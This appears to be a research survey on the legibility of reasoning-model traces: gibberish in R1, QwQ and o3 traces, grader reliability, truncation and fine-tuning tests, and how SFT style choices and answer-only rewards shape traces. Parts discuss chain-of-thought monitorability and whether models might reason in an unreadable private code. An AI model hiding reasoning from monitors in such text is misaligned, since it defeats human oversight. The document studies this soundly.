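Replying to the rerun, Jose called it convincing and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results. He wrote that he should have tested how well each company's copy performed instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He also wrote that the study should have been a modest blog post about some of the results. A conclusive check would need DeepSeek's own copy of R1 as a reference, but the company no longer offers the model through its interface.

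According to nostalgebraist, token soup can appear in answers as well as traces, but Jose's models always returned to readable answers. Perhaps answers are so short and formulaic that the next token is rarely in doubt, so small server errors seldom change it. The contrast between a garbled trace and a clean answer doesn't prove that training caused the garbling.

The corrected R1 score of 2.28 is well below R1-Zero's 4.59, so DeepSeek's readable example traces and language reward might have made a large difference, although they seemed to make hardly any when R1's score was 4.30. The size of the improvement remains unknown, because nostalgebraist reran only R1 and is sceptical of the R1-Zero score too. The correction also weakens the case for RL as the cause of unreadable traces, which relied partly on the contrast between R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

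Jose thinks the results for QwQ depend less on which company runs the model, though he isn't confident of this. This matters because he used QwQ for his main tests of whether the odd text helps.

### What the graders measure

The scores also depend on the grader. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (Bernick, 2026) describes difficulties in reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it. In a comment on Jose's post, Bernick adds that R1's high scores were hard to reproduce, that different grader models gave inconsistent scores, and that the graders seemed to react to Chinese words even when these made sense in context. Bernick considers such scores useful for a first pass but too imprecise to show whether a model needs the unreadable text.

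Jose heard from others that his grader had marked down reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. He thinks this was a smaller problem than the hosting. According to the grader's comments in nostalgebraist's rerun, one of the three traces that scored 5 lost marks partly because its chemical notation might confuse a reader who doesn't know it, though a chemist would read the trace easily. On a test with many chemistry questions, this kind of marking can make a model's traces look worse than they are.

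Some ratings combine several qualities in one number. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), which reports the temperature and length experiments with small Qwen models, the grader's score covered non-English text, grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and wordiness. A correct but wordy trace could therefore lose marks, as could one full of nonsense.

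Results from different graders can therefore conflict. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also had a language model rate traces for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They checked that the grader could detect deliberate damage to traces, then used it to rate traces from several leading models on difficult tests. The traces scored well.

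Reasoning models differ in how often their traces become unreadable. R1 seems to produce gibberish only rarely on questions of this kind when the server running it works properly, which agrees with what Marjanović and colleagues found when they read its traces. nostalgebraist describes o3's typical trace on the same test as odd but readable at first, and soon nonsensical. That is one person's impression, but it fits Schoen's remark that o3's unusual words were more common on GPQA than in the safety tests.

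### Cutting a trace where it becomes unreadable

Even uncommon gibberish would be a problem if it helped models reason, because developers would then lose accuracy by training it away. Jose tested this by giving QwQ only the readable part of its own traces. He cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave the shortened trace to a fresh copy of the model, and closed the reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. When he let it continue reasoning, it usually wrote at least as much again.

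His post reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers, while the abstract of his paper reports a 53% drop in accuracy. If both are relative changes, they can describe the same result, because one is a percentage of the original wrong answers and the other a percentage of the original right answers. Suppose QwQ originally gets 40 answers out of 100 right and 60 wrong, and cutting the traces makes 21 of the right answers wrong. Accuracy then falls by 53%, from 40 to 19, and errors rise by 35%, from 60 to 81. Jose's grading scheme also had a category for partially correct answers, which could add to the difference between the two figures.

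Jose concluded that the unreadable parts are useful to the model, but his cut removes everything after the first unreadable chunk, including any good reasoning. A commenter on the post invented an example in which a model adds 43, 29, 86 and 12. It adds the first two numbers to get 72, writes "marinade marinade", and then works out 158 and 170 with more marinades between the numbers. Cutting the trace at the first "marinade" would also remove the last two sums, so the model would probably do worse even though the word "marinade" did nothing.

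Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. This makes it less likely that he was discarding readable text that shared a chunk with gibberish. The objection about later text still applies, because he again discarded everything after the cut.

A better test would delete only the nonsense words and keep the rest. The commenter expected that a capable model could do this with little loss of accuracy. Jose doubted that models could tell nonsense words from meaningful ones. When he asked a Claude model to explain one of the unreadable passages, the reply expressed only confusion. He also pointed out that a reader must have seen other o3 traces to recognize "watchers" as meaningful. An editor without that experience might delete it.

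Editing a trace causes a further problem, because a model may do badly with any trace unlike those it normally writes. Jose cites an earlier experiment in which models lost 3 to 4% of their performance after training on paraphrased traces. He thinks the abrupt ending matters little in his own test, since the text is usually no longer in proper sentences by the point where he cuts it.

Unfamiliarity may have mattered more in a case described by Caleb Biddulph, another researcher. When a model that others had built to decide on loan applications had to answer immediately, its performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3%. Biddulph thinks leaving out the usual text simply confused the model. If he is right, a fall in accuracy after cutting a trace shows only that the model had got used to the missing part.

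### Whether gibberish goes with better answers

Another way to test whether the odd text helps is to compare unedited traces. Jose sampled QwQ 100 times on each question and checked whether more readable traces were more likely to reach correct answers. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of r = 0.061.

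A correlation of that size means readability accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The differences between questions may be noise, because 100 samples can produce correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction by chance. An unreliable grader would also push the correlation towards zero, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

The result counts against the idea that QwQ has found a private language that works better than English, but it doesn't show that the odd text is useless. The correlation would also be near zero if the model could reason equally well in either form. Jose made a similar point about R1's wrong answers on Targon, arguing that unreadable reasoning might be worse than readable reasoning but still better than none. In reply, nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun couldn't rule this out, but suspected that the gibberish from Targon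 hadn't helped at all.

Bernick instead gave QwQ complete traces, including the gibberish. In the comment on Jose's post, Bernick describes having the model write several answers from each trace and comparing their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on that question. Less readable traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared once Bernick accounted for trace length, so it probably came from the longer traces containing more reasoning. Bernick left this experiment out of the main post because it relied on the same doubtful scores.

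Reasoning models were also more likely to write unreadable traces on harder questions. Traces get longer on hard questions and less readable as they go on, so Jose adjusted the scores for length, and the pattern remained. The adjustment is rough if it treats unreadable text as evenly spread, since most of it comes late in a trace. If the pattern is real, the models may rely on odd text to solve harder problems. Their language could equally be breaking down when they are stuck, which is closer to what Apollo saw in GPT-5.3-Codex, where foreign words were more common in repetitive loops.

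### A proposed fine-tuning test

Jose considered three explanations for the odd text. It might be a meaningless side effect of unstable RL, a compressed code that carries the reasoning, or what Biddulph calls vestigial reasoning, which persists because training rewarded it when it appeared in successful attempts. Jose rejected the compressed code because of the near-zero correlation, and the truncation test made him doubt that the text was wholly meaningless. He favoured a version of the vestigial explanation in which the odd tokens contain no reasoning but still trigger forward passes that do useful computation.

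Biddulph objected that "vestigial" implies useless. On his view, the tokens may have helped earlier in training, or may never have helped, and the trained model merely expects to see them. Both accounts predict that accuracy will fall when someone removes the tokens. They differ over what happens once the model has had a chance to adapt, and Biddulph proposed a test of this:

1. Sample traces and answers from the original model.
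2. Delete the unreadable tokens, or replace them with dots in case the model uses the extra forward passes.
3. Fine-tune the model on the edited traces with the original answers.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original model.

If the deleted text carried no information, the model should learn to do about as well without it. Another commenter had suggested nearly the same experiment and gave a 90% chance that performance would drop by no more than 3% for any of the models in Jose's study. Jose expected a larger drop for traces at least as unreadable as o3's, though a smaller one than in his truncation test. He wrote that he had wanted to try the idea but never did.

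If accuracy held up, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't need the odd text. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the text might have been useful or the editor might have deleted meaningful words by mistake, as Jose expects an editor to do. Comparing deletion with replacement by dots would help separate the value of the words from the value of the extra passes.

The high-temperature experiments with small Qwen models come close to this test. According to *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the strange words occasionally stood in for a name or for a phrase at the start of a step, but they didn't seem to encode any of the reasoning. This supports Biddulph's account for small models on school mathematics, where the problems may be too easy for a private shorthand to be worth learning.

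### Whether weaker models can use the traces

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested whether small models could make use of a trace, which ratings of style don't measure. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, GPQA and logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They gave part of each trace to one of two much weaker models, with 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and had it finish the problem. They used only problems that all the stronger models had solved.

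Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the places where a trace could stop:

FOTU = (1/|X|) Σₓ μ(x)

where x is the percentage of the trace's steps that the weak model has read, X is the set of percentages tested (2, 4, … 100), and μ(x) is the weak models' accuracy at that point. A trace scores well if a weak reader can take over early and still reach the right answer.

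| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 58% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a later version) | 70% | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 10 |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 68% | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |

Roytburg and colleagues' claim that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer is too broad. Kimi-K2 and R1 were among the most accurate models and ranked first and third for transfer. Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer was only −0.35.

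The gpt-oss traces can look as tidy as final answers, but weak models gained relatively little from those of the larger gpt-oss model. R1 and QwQ write long, repetitive traces that keep changing direction, and these helped much more. Short traces often leave out steps that a strong model can fill in but a weak one can't. The same percentage of a longer trace also contains more text, and transfer did rise with length. The ranking stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two versions.

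QwQ's high rank doesn't show that weak models can read gibberish. Every stronger model had solved these problems, so many were probably among the easier ones, on which QwQ is less likely to write gibberish. The readers were also language models, and a long trace may tire a human reader.

The researchers also had weak models judge whether complete traces were correct. In one version of the test, a larger model had inserted an error in the middle of a trace and carried it through to the end. On mathematics, traces from models that ranked high for transfer were easier to check, and the weak judges raised fewer false alarms on them. On GPQA, transfer made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for length, probably because the weak judges didn't know enough science.

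Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores three ordinary open reward models gave to traces that had led to correct answers had almost no relation to how well those traces transferred. Training with such a reward model would therefore do little to make a model write traces that others can use.

### Which steps change the outcome

A readable trace can still give a poor idea of which steps mattered most to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) show this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* with two sentences from one solution to a geometry problem. Both begin with "Alternatively" and raise a possible mistake, the first in the setup of the problem and the second in the position of point A. The first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

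To measure this, the researchers stopped the model after each step and had it finish the solution 50 times. They counted how often it reached the same answer as in the original trace. The importance of a step is its advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the text so far and a is the next step. V is the chance of reaching that answer before the model writes the step, and Q is the chance afterwards. GRPO also calculates an advantage, but it gives one value to a whole attempt, whereas this one belongs to a single step. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

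The tests used small Qwen3 models, mostly on mathematics problems and mostly with thinking mode off. In the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was even lower with thinking on. Much of the benefit of thinking came from problems on which the model was already likely to succeed at the first step. This was the case in 24% of responses without thinking and 61% with it.

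Other models, acting as judges, were poor at picking out the consequential steps from the text. On the scale that Du and colleagues used, guessing scores about 0.02, and measurement noise limits even a perfect judge to roughly 0.5 or 0.6. The best judge without special training scored between a ninth and a sixth of that maximum. Judges trained for the task reached 0.18 to 0.32 on solutions with wrong answers but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because the model that wrote them often invents the answer in the last step, which is an easy clue.

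A step may be necessary even if writing it down doesn't change the model's chance of success. For example, if a model always works out the same subtotal from a given point, writing the subtotal down doesn't make success more likely, but the model might fail if someone deleted it. The 2% figure therefore doesn't mean that models could drop the other 98%.

It does make the spread of useless text easier to understand, because outcome rewards credit idle steps as much as the rest of a successful attempt. Jose offers a related explanation for the decline into gibberish. He suggests that strong RL may concentrate on a few tokens that move the reasoning forward and neglect the wording around them, and he cites work showing that RL can work better when it trains on only the fifth of tokens where the model is least certain. But the steps that Du and colleagues studied were readable, so a few important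 steps among many idle ones aren't enough to produce gibberish.

Their method also avoids one weakness of the truncation test, because the model continues from its own unedited text. Researchers could have QwQ finish its solutions from just before and just after each unreadable stretch, then compare how often it answers correctly. If the rate were higher after the stretch, the stretch would have helped. An unchanged rate would be harder to interpret, because QwQ might write similar gibberish whenever it restarted from the earlier point.

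## Example traces written in a chosen style

SFT shapes the wording of a trace because developers choose how the example traces sound, whereas outcome rewards leave the wording open. Much of the contrast between R1's chatty traces and its formal answers comes from examples that DeepSeek had people and models write for this purpose.

### How one example teaches two styles

*HEAL* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate large ones, splits the quantity that SFT minimizes into two sums. With x for the prompt and z for the trace, as before, the loss on one example is

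L = −Σ log π(trace token | x and the trace so far) − Σ log π(answer token | x, z and the answer so far)

Nothing in this formula requires the trace and the answer to share a style. If the examples switch from chatty to formal at the marker that separates the trace from the answer, the model learns to switch there too.

Every token in an example trace adds to the training loss, whether or not it helps to solve the problem. Suppose an example contains "Hmm" where the model would write it one time in a thousand, and later a digit that the model predicts with 90% probability. Using natural logarithms, the "Hmm" adds about 6.9 to the loss and the digit about 0.1, so early in training the unfamiliar word has far more influence on the weights. When training instead rewards correct answers, "Hmm" becomes more common only if it appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

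### R1's cold start

The raw material for R1's first round of SFT, the cold start, came from R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the preparation once in general terms and once in detail. Put together, the steps were roughly these:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning problems and had R1-Zero write several responses to each, at a temperature of 1.
2. It kept responses with a correct result and a readable format. A mathematics program compared the results with the known solutions, and simple rules caught repetition and mixed languages.
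3. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model received these rewritten traces as examples and rewrote many more in the same style.
5. DeepSeek-V3 tidied both the traces and the answers, with an instruction to translate the trace into the language of the question.
6. People checked the model's rewritten versions.

DeepSeek wanted the annotators to aim for traces that began by making sense of the problem, continued with detailed reasoning that included reflection and checking, and used the first person throughout. Marjanović and colleagues later found a similar sequence of stages in R1's traces, and they warn that data curation and SFT may have strongly influenced the patterns in R1's reasoning that look human. Annotators could make the rechecking more regular and more conversational, but it predates the cold start, since R1-Zero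 already wrote "Wait" and went back over its algebra.

DeepSeek says its motive was mainly to improve the product, since users tend to find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning sounds like a person thinking in the first person. R1-Zero usually used "we" or no pronouns, while R1 uses "I" more often. The company acknowledges that this voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It says R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

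The robe problem, where R1 had to add 2 and 1, shows why this warning matters. Early in the trace, R1 writes "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". This is implausible as an estimate of its own ability, because R1 solves far harder competition problems. The remark makes more sense as part of a voice that the model learned.

The rewriting may also have removed something useful. DeepSeek concedes that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond what people would think to write. If some of their oddities were helpful, the annotators would have had trouble telling them from the rest.

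### The prompt for polished answers

R1-Zero's answers gave only the result, so the cold start also needed new answers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote them from the question and the trace, following a prompt with these rules:

- Stay consistent with the trace, and add no reasoning or conclusions that it doesn't contain.
- Show the key steps in well-formatted LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and put the result in a box.
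- Be clean and concise, and avoid colloquial language.
- Don't use phrases such as "thought process".
- Start with the solution right away, and don't try to solve the problem independently.

DeepSeek had the traces in its training examples rewritten to be more conversational and the answers written more formally. The model learned both styles from the same examples.

The rules also explain some features of R1's answers that readers might otherwise attribute to the model's own judgement. An answer written this way has no false starts because V3 had to pick out the key steps of a finished trace. It doesn't refer to the earlier reasoning because the prompt prohibited that. The consistency requirement may also be why the answer to the n = 12 problem still includes part of the geometric idea that the model had dropped, though an earlier version of R1, not V3, wrote that example.

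### The set of 800,000 examples

After the cold start and a stage of RL, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples for the second round of SFT. The model's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", even though it had learned from rewritten traces and been rewarded for keeping to one language. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare results with a reference answer when a fixed rule couldn't check them.

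The filters against mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks explain some of the formatting in R1's traces. For instance, the filters would have removed the trace in the coding example if its program lines had been in a code block.

In the cold start, DeepSeek rewrote traces in the style it wanted. In the second round, it mostly selected from what the model wrote, so a conversational voice had to be there already. That round trained a new model from the base model, which could learn its predecessor's style only from the text of the examples. Mathematics and code made up about 92% of that text and general requests about 6%, based on the average lengths DeepSeek reports.

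For some of the roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a trace before the answer. Simple messages such as "hello" got no trace. The company says the traces should have short paragraphs and a conversational tone, without technical formatting such as Markdown headings and bold type. Most importantly, each trace should start by working out who the user is, what situation they are in and what they need, including needs they haven't stated.

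One example responds to a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace opens with "Okay, I need to help the user", and the next sentence begins with "Hmm". The rest covers an underwater setting, two possible rhyme schemes, a surprise at the end and a plan for two stanzas. But the trace contains no draft lines, and the eight-line poem appears complete in the answer. If the trace were unpolished because the model was still composing, we would expect it to include rejected lines and rhymes, so its informality probably comes from the instructions.

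Such traces can be useful even though their tone was chosen in advance. Annotators checked them for accuracy, and DeepSeek reports that they made the model better at interpreting requests, for instance by drawing attention to a required format.

### Passing the style on to other models

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's responses. DeepSeek made its six distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, without RL, on the same 800,000 examples it used for R1. The distilled models therefore learned from the same mixture of chatty traces and formal answers.

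Far fewer examples are enough to teach a model the style. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on R1's responses to 920 old AIME problems. They kept every response, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. They compared the resulting model with three that other teams had trained from the same base model using only outcome-based RL.

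| Model | Training after pretraining | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Average response in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 16.8% | 1,148 |
| SimpleRL-32B | Outcome-based RL | 27.3% | 1,182 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Outcome-based RL | 41.9% | 10,174 |
| DAPO-32B | Outcome-based RL | 50.6% | 7,916 |
| Distilled model | SFT on 920 responses from R1 | 61.2% | 13,975 |

On one problem, DAPO-32B began "To approach this math problem step by step" and worked through numbered steps. The distilled model began "Okay, so I need to find" and soon wrote "Hmm" and "Wait". Across the AIME 2024 problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" were common in the distilled model's responses and almost absent from DAPO-32B's. The other two RL models were similar to DAPO-32B. The distilled model's use of these words closely resembled R1's, while the RL models' use resembled the base model's.

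The distilled model wrote more text, but length can't explain why the words were almost missing elsewhere. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B averaged over 10,000 tokens per response without R1's chatty style. In this comparison, only training on examples from R1 produced that style. The teams used different prompts and training problems, so this isn't a controlled comparison of SFT and RL.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a more precise way to trace such habits, which is to compare the probabilities that the teacher and the original student would have given each sentence the distilled model writes. A sentence probably comes from whichever model would have given it a much higher probability. The remaining sentences were already likely in both models, and distillation may or may not have made them more likely. Even a sentence that comes from the teacher may be one the student could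 already write, as in the example of "Hmm", which a base model can write but rarely does.

### Whether the manner helps

Hu and colleagues tested how much the distilled model relied on its new vocabulary by blocking the most distinctive words, including "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but". Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on the easier MATH-500. The model was still about as accurate as the best RL model.

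The model also expressed doubt in other ways. In one response, it switched from English to Chinese to write that a method might take a long time and that there might be a better one. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to count how often the responses tried a new approach or checked their own progress. With the words blocked, new approaches on AIME 2024 fell from 7.86 to 4.39 per response, and checks fell from 7.64 to 4.56. They conclude that the model had learned R1's habits of reasoning as well as its words.

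The drop in accuracy doesn't show that chattiness helps. Any argument is hard to write without "but", and the blocking itself may have disrupted the model, as in the tests that blocked whole scripts. The test also can't separate the effect of the word "wait" from that of the check that usually follows it.

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified patterns of structure and vocabulary in successful traces, then constructed artificial traces with the same patterns. Student models trained on these did about as well as those trained on traces from a real reasoning model. Performance improved even when the artificial traces led to wrong answers. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning depends heavily on surface patterns.

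"Surface" may be too strong a word, since the patterns included structure. A trace in which the model checks a result and then tries something else teaches the student to do the same, even if that check is wrong. On that reading, the two studies agree fairly well. Students benefit from learning to reconsider, and they learn R1's phrases for it at the same time.

Students can also copy a habit without learning when it is useful. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distillation can lead students to reproduce long, unnecessary reasoning. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, which tested 14 models, found that the effort of teachers trained with RL rose with difficulty much as human effort does, with a correlation of 0.64. It argues that students pick up the length of the teacher's traces but not this relationship.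 At least one student does adjust its effort to some extent, since the model from Hu and colleagues used 13,975 tokens on AIME 2024 and only 4,239 on the easier MATH-500.

### Voices made to order

Because SFT copies wording so readily, some researchers now prompt a model to write example traces in a chosen voice. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) used training questions that had answers but no traces. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer, asked for a concise summary of the reasoning, and told it to begin with "Okay, ". That opening sounds like someone starting on a problem, although the model already had the answer. After two attempts, they had usable traces for 2,408 of 2,674 examples.

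*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) includes a prompt for changing a trace's style. A Qwen3 model received a trace from Google's Gemini and a sample of its own writing, with instructions to keep Gemini's logic and final answer but copy the sample's tone, wordiness and language structure. gpt-oss-120b didn't follow these instructions well and needed different wording.

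The style of example traces matters partly because an unfamiliar voice may make a student model reason worse. The online article *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* describes Qwen models that normally wrote mathematics in LaTeX and Markdown but stopped after training on the outputs of a small Llama model, which seldom uses either in chat. The article argues that such models lose ability because RL taught them to reason only in their own style. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* similarly reports that small models often learned less from a stronger model's polished written mathematics solutions than from solutions they had written themselves, even though the polished ones received higher quality scores.

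The 920 responses from R1 were also in an unfamiliar style, but they improved Qwen2.5-32B greatly. The likely difference is that Qwen2.5-32B was a base model, with no reasoning style from RL to lose, and R1 reasoned much better than it did. How much a new style hurts the student therefore probably depends on what the student could already do.

### Style choices in Qwen3 and Magistral

Alibaba also began Qwen3's reasoning training with a cold start, using traces from its earlier model QwQ-32B. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the company first removed questions that were hard to verify or that an ordinary model could answer without a trace. It then sampled several responses to each remaining question and rejected those that:

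- reached a wrong answer
- contained substantial repetition
- were clearly guesses without adequate reasoning
- had a trace and an answer that didn't agree
- mixed languages or changed style inappropriately
- looked too similar to questions reserved for testing

The rule on mixed languages mattered because QwQ-32B often switched languages on Chinese problems. But these rules only keep a trace consistent and don't specify a tone, so a trace that is chatty throughout can pass. Qwen3's "Wait" and "Hmm" may therefore have come from QwQ-32B, although later training could have added to them.

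The French company Mistral instead set the styles of the trace and the final answer for its first reasoning model, Magistral Medium, in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before each problem. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the company trained this model with RL alone and used no traces from existing reasoning models. The prompt instructs the model to draft its thoughts as if on scratch paper and to "be as casual and as long as you want", then to write a concise, self-contained summary using Markdown and LaTeX.

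Mistral used casual wording in its prompt mainly because it increased the model's entropy, which made the model's attempts more varied and gave RL more approaches to reinforce. The rewards covered correctness, layout, length and language but not tone. The layout reward required a boxed result for mathematical answers and a code block for programming answers. The prompt made casual traces more likely from the start, and RL then reinforced whichever ones led to correct answers.

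| Model | Source of example traces | What shaped the trace's style | What shaped the answer's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, cold start | R1-Zero | Rewriting by people and models | A prompt asking for a clean, formal solution |
| R1, second SFT round | An earlier R1, and DeepSeek-V3 for some general requests | The earlier model's voice, filters and style principles | Mostly the earlier model's habits |
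| Qwen3, cold start | QwQ-32B | The older model's voice and filters | The older model's habits and a check against the trace |
| Magistral Medium | None | A prompt asking for casual notes | A prompt asking for a concise summary, and layout rewards |

Mistral gave its smaller model, Magistral Small, a cold start with examples from Magistral Medium. A style first requested in a prompt could therefore pass to Magistral Small through the examples it learned to imitate.

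## Grading the answer and grading the trace

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that in R1's second RL stage, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, while the safety reward model scored both the answer and the trace. Scores based only on the answer still affect the trace, because training uses them to update the weights that produce both.

### What R1's graders could see

The reward in this stage was a sum:

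R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

R_reasoning applies to problems with checkable results and combines the accuracy and format rewards. R_general applies to other requests and combines a reward model's score with the format reward. R_language is the language consistency reward.

Each general request belonged to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, so only one of the two reward models scored it. If a user asked for travel advice, the wording of the trace could directly affect the reward only through the language it was written in. A muddled trace did not lower the reward as long as it stayed in one language and led to a good answer.

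The safety model did take the trace as input, but it was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. Its score therefore measured whether the text was harmful, not whether it was clear.

DeepSeek added general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, so the helpfulness model had fairly little time to shape R1's answers, which already had a formal style from the SFT examples.

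A common explanation for the contrast between traces and answers is that outcome-based RL produces both styles. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) proposes this explicitly as a hypothesis. Because only the final answer counts, the model would use the trace in whatever way gets results and learn to present a clean answer that leaves out the process. R1-Zero's traces fit this explanation, but its answers don't, since they were bare results.

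### How an answer's score reaches the trace

Suppose a grader reads only the answer y and the attempt ends up with advantage A. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the attempt moves the weights in the direction

A · [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

where x is the prompt and z the trace, as before. The grader never saw z, but z still appears in the update. Spillover can happen through either term in the brackets.

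The term for the trace reinforces whatever the model wrote before a well-rated answer. Suppose a model writes a letter of apology four times, drafting it in full and politely in two of the traces and only jotting down ideas in the other two. If the grader prefers the letters that began as drafts, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update makes polite drafts more common in traces. If the grader prefers the other two letters, the update makes jotting more common. Reinforcement therefore makes traces more like answers only where answer-like traces lead to higher-rated answers.

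The term for the answer can also affect the trace, because the same weights produce both. Training that makes full sentences and a courteous tone more likely in the answer may make them more likely in the trace too. The size of this effect depends on how sharply the model distinguishes the two parts of its output. R1 learned a clear distinction from its example responses, but a model without such examples has less basis for separating the two styles.

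Rewarding the final answer can also change the trace, both by reinforcing the trace's tokens and by changing weights that the trace and answer share. Developers could block these effects, but the methods have drawbacks. If they leave the trace's tokens out of the update, the reward no longer reinforces traces, but it also can't teach the model to plan better answers. If they use separate networks for the trace and the answer, the answer's style can't spread through shared weights, but they have to train and run two models. They would also have to withhold the answer's score from the network that writes the trace, or the score would still reinforce traces.

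### Experiments on shared weights

Hybrid models show how easily a style can cross from one part of a model's output to another. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 let users switch off thinking, in which case the software inserts an empty trace and the model goes straight to its visible response. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off, using GRPO and a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems.

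The researchers tested the models on 90 AIME problems and counted words and phrases that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check". The rates in the last column are calculated from their averages.

| Model | Tokens per response | Reflection words per response | Reflection words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 0.5 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 0.7 → 1.5 |
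| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 0.5 → 0.7 |

The largest model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. The original models used roughly seven reflection words per 1,000 tokens with thinking turned on, so the trained models had moved only part of the way towards the style of a trace.

Counting words can mislead, because any model that works harder on a problem may write "wait" more often. Zhu and colleagues therefore also used the original model as a judge. For each response y, they calculated

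LLR(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log π₀(yₜ | thinking on) − log π₀(yₜ | thinking off)]

where |y| is the number of tokens, and π₀ gives the original model's probability for each token after the ones before it. The score is higher when the response looks more like something the original model would write in its thinking mode. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses scored higher than the original's responses without thinking in 94% of comparisons.

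The researchers then exaggerated the effect of training by running the model with weights W₀ + cΔW, where W₀ is the original weights and ΔW is the change that RL made. At c = 3, 51% of the responses contained the marker that normally ends a trace, although the model had not opened one. The marker typically appeared 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in ordinary thinking mode. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 responses with thinking off, and the reward didn't depend on it. These weights are far from any the model had during training, but the result is hard to explain unless RL had pushed the model towards its thinking mode.

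The team found that the rewards were a likely cause. Among responses to the same question, those that GRPO reinforced tended to be more like traces, so the updates moved the model towards writing that way.

*Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) reports a weaker version of the effect. After training with traces, a model running without them used words such as "wait" and "check" more than it otherwise would, but often less than a tenth as much as in thinking mode.

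In both studies, style spread from the trace to the visible response, rather than from a polished answer to the trace. The studies show that shared weights let the style of one part of the output affect the other, but the pressure may not be equally strong in both directions. With thinking off, the model could reason only in its visible response, and a trace-like style helped it get the right result. A formal tone in the trace might not help in the same way.

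But training on answers can affect traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, researchers fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that came with explanations but no traces. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing valid traces on chemistry questions altogether, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The effect extended to school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. Only 60% of Qwen3-8B's responses there still had a valid trace. The responses with valid traces were correct 98% of the time, compared with 80% for all its mathematics responses.

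The examples in those runs had an empty trace or none at all, and the models learned to copy that, so the runs aren't clear evidence of spillover. In further runs, the researchers computed the training loss only on the answer's tokens. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept nearly all their traces on mathematics and code. But by the end, OLMo-3-7B wrote a valid trace for only 53% of the mathematics problems, mostly because its traces broke off partway. So, at least outside chemistry, fine-tuning on answers alone disrupted one model's traces but barely affected those of the others.

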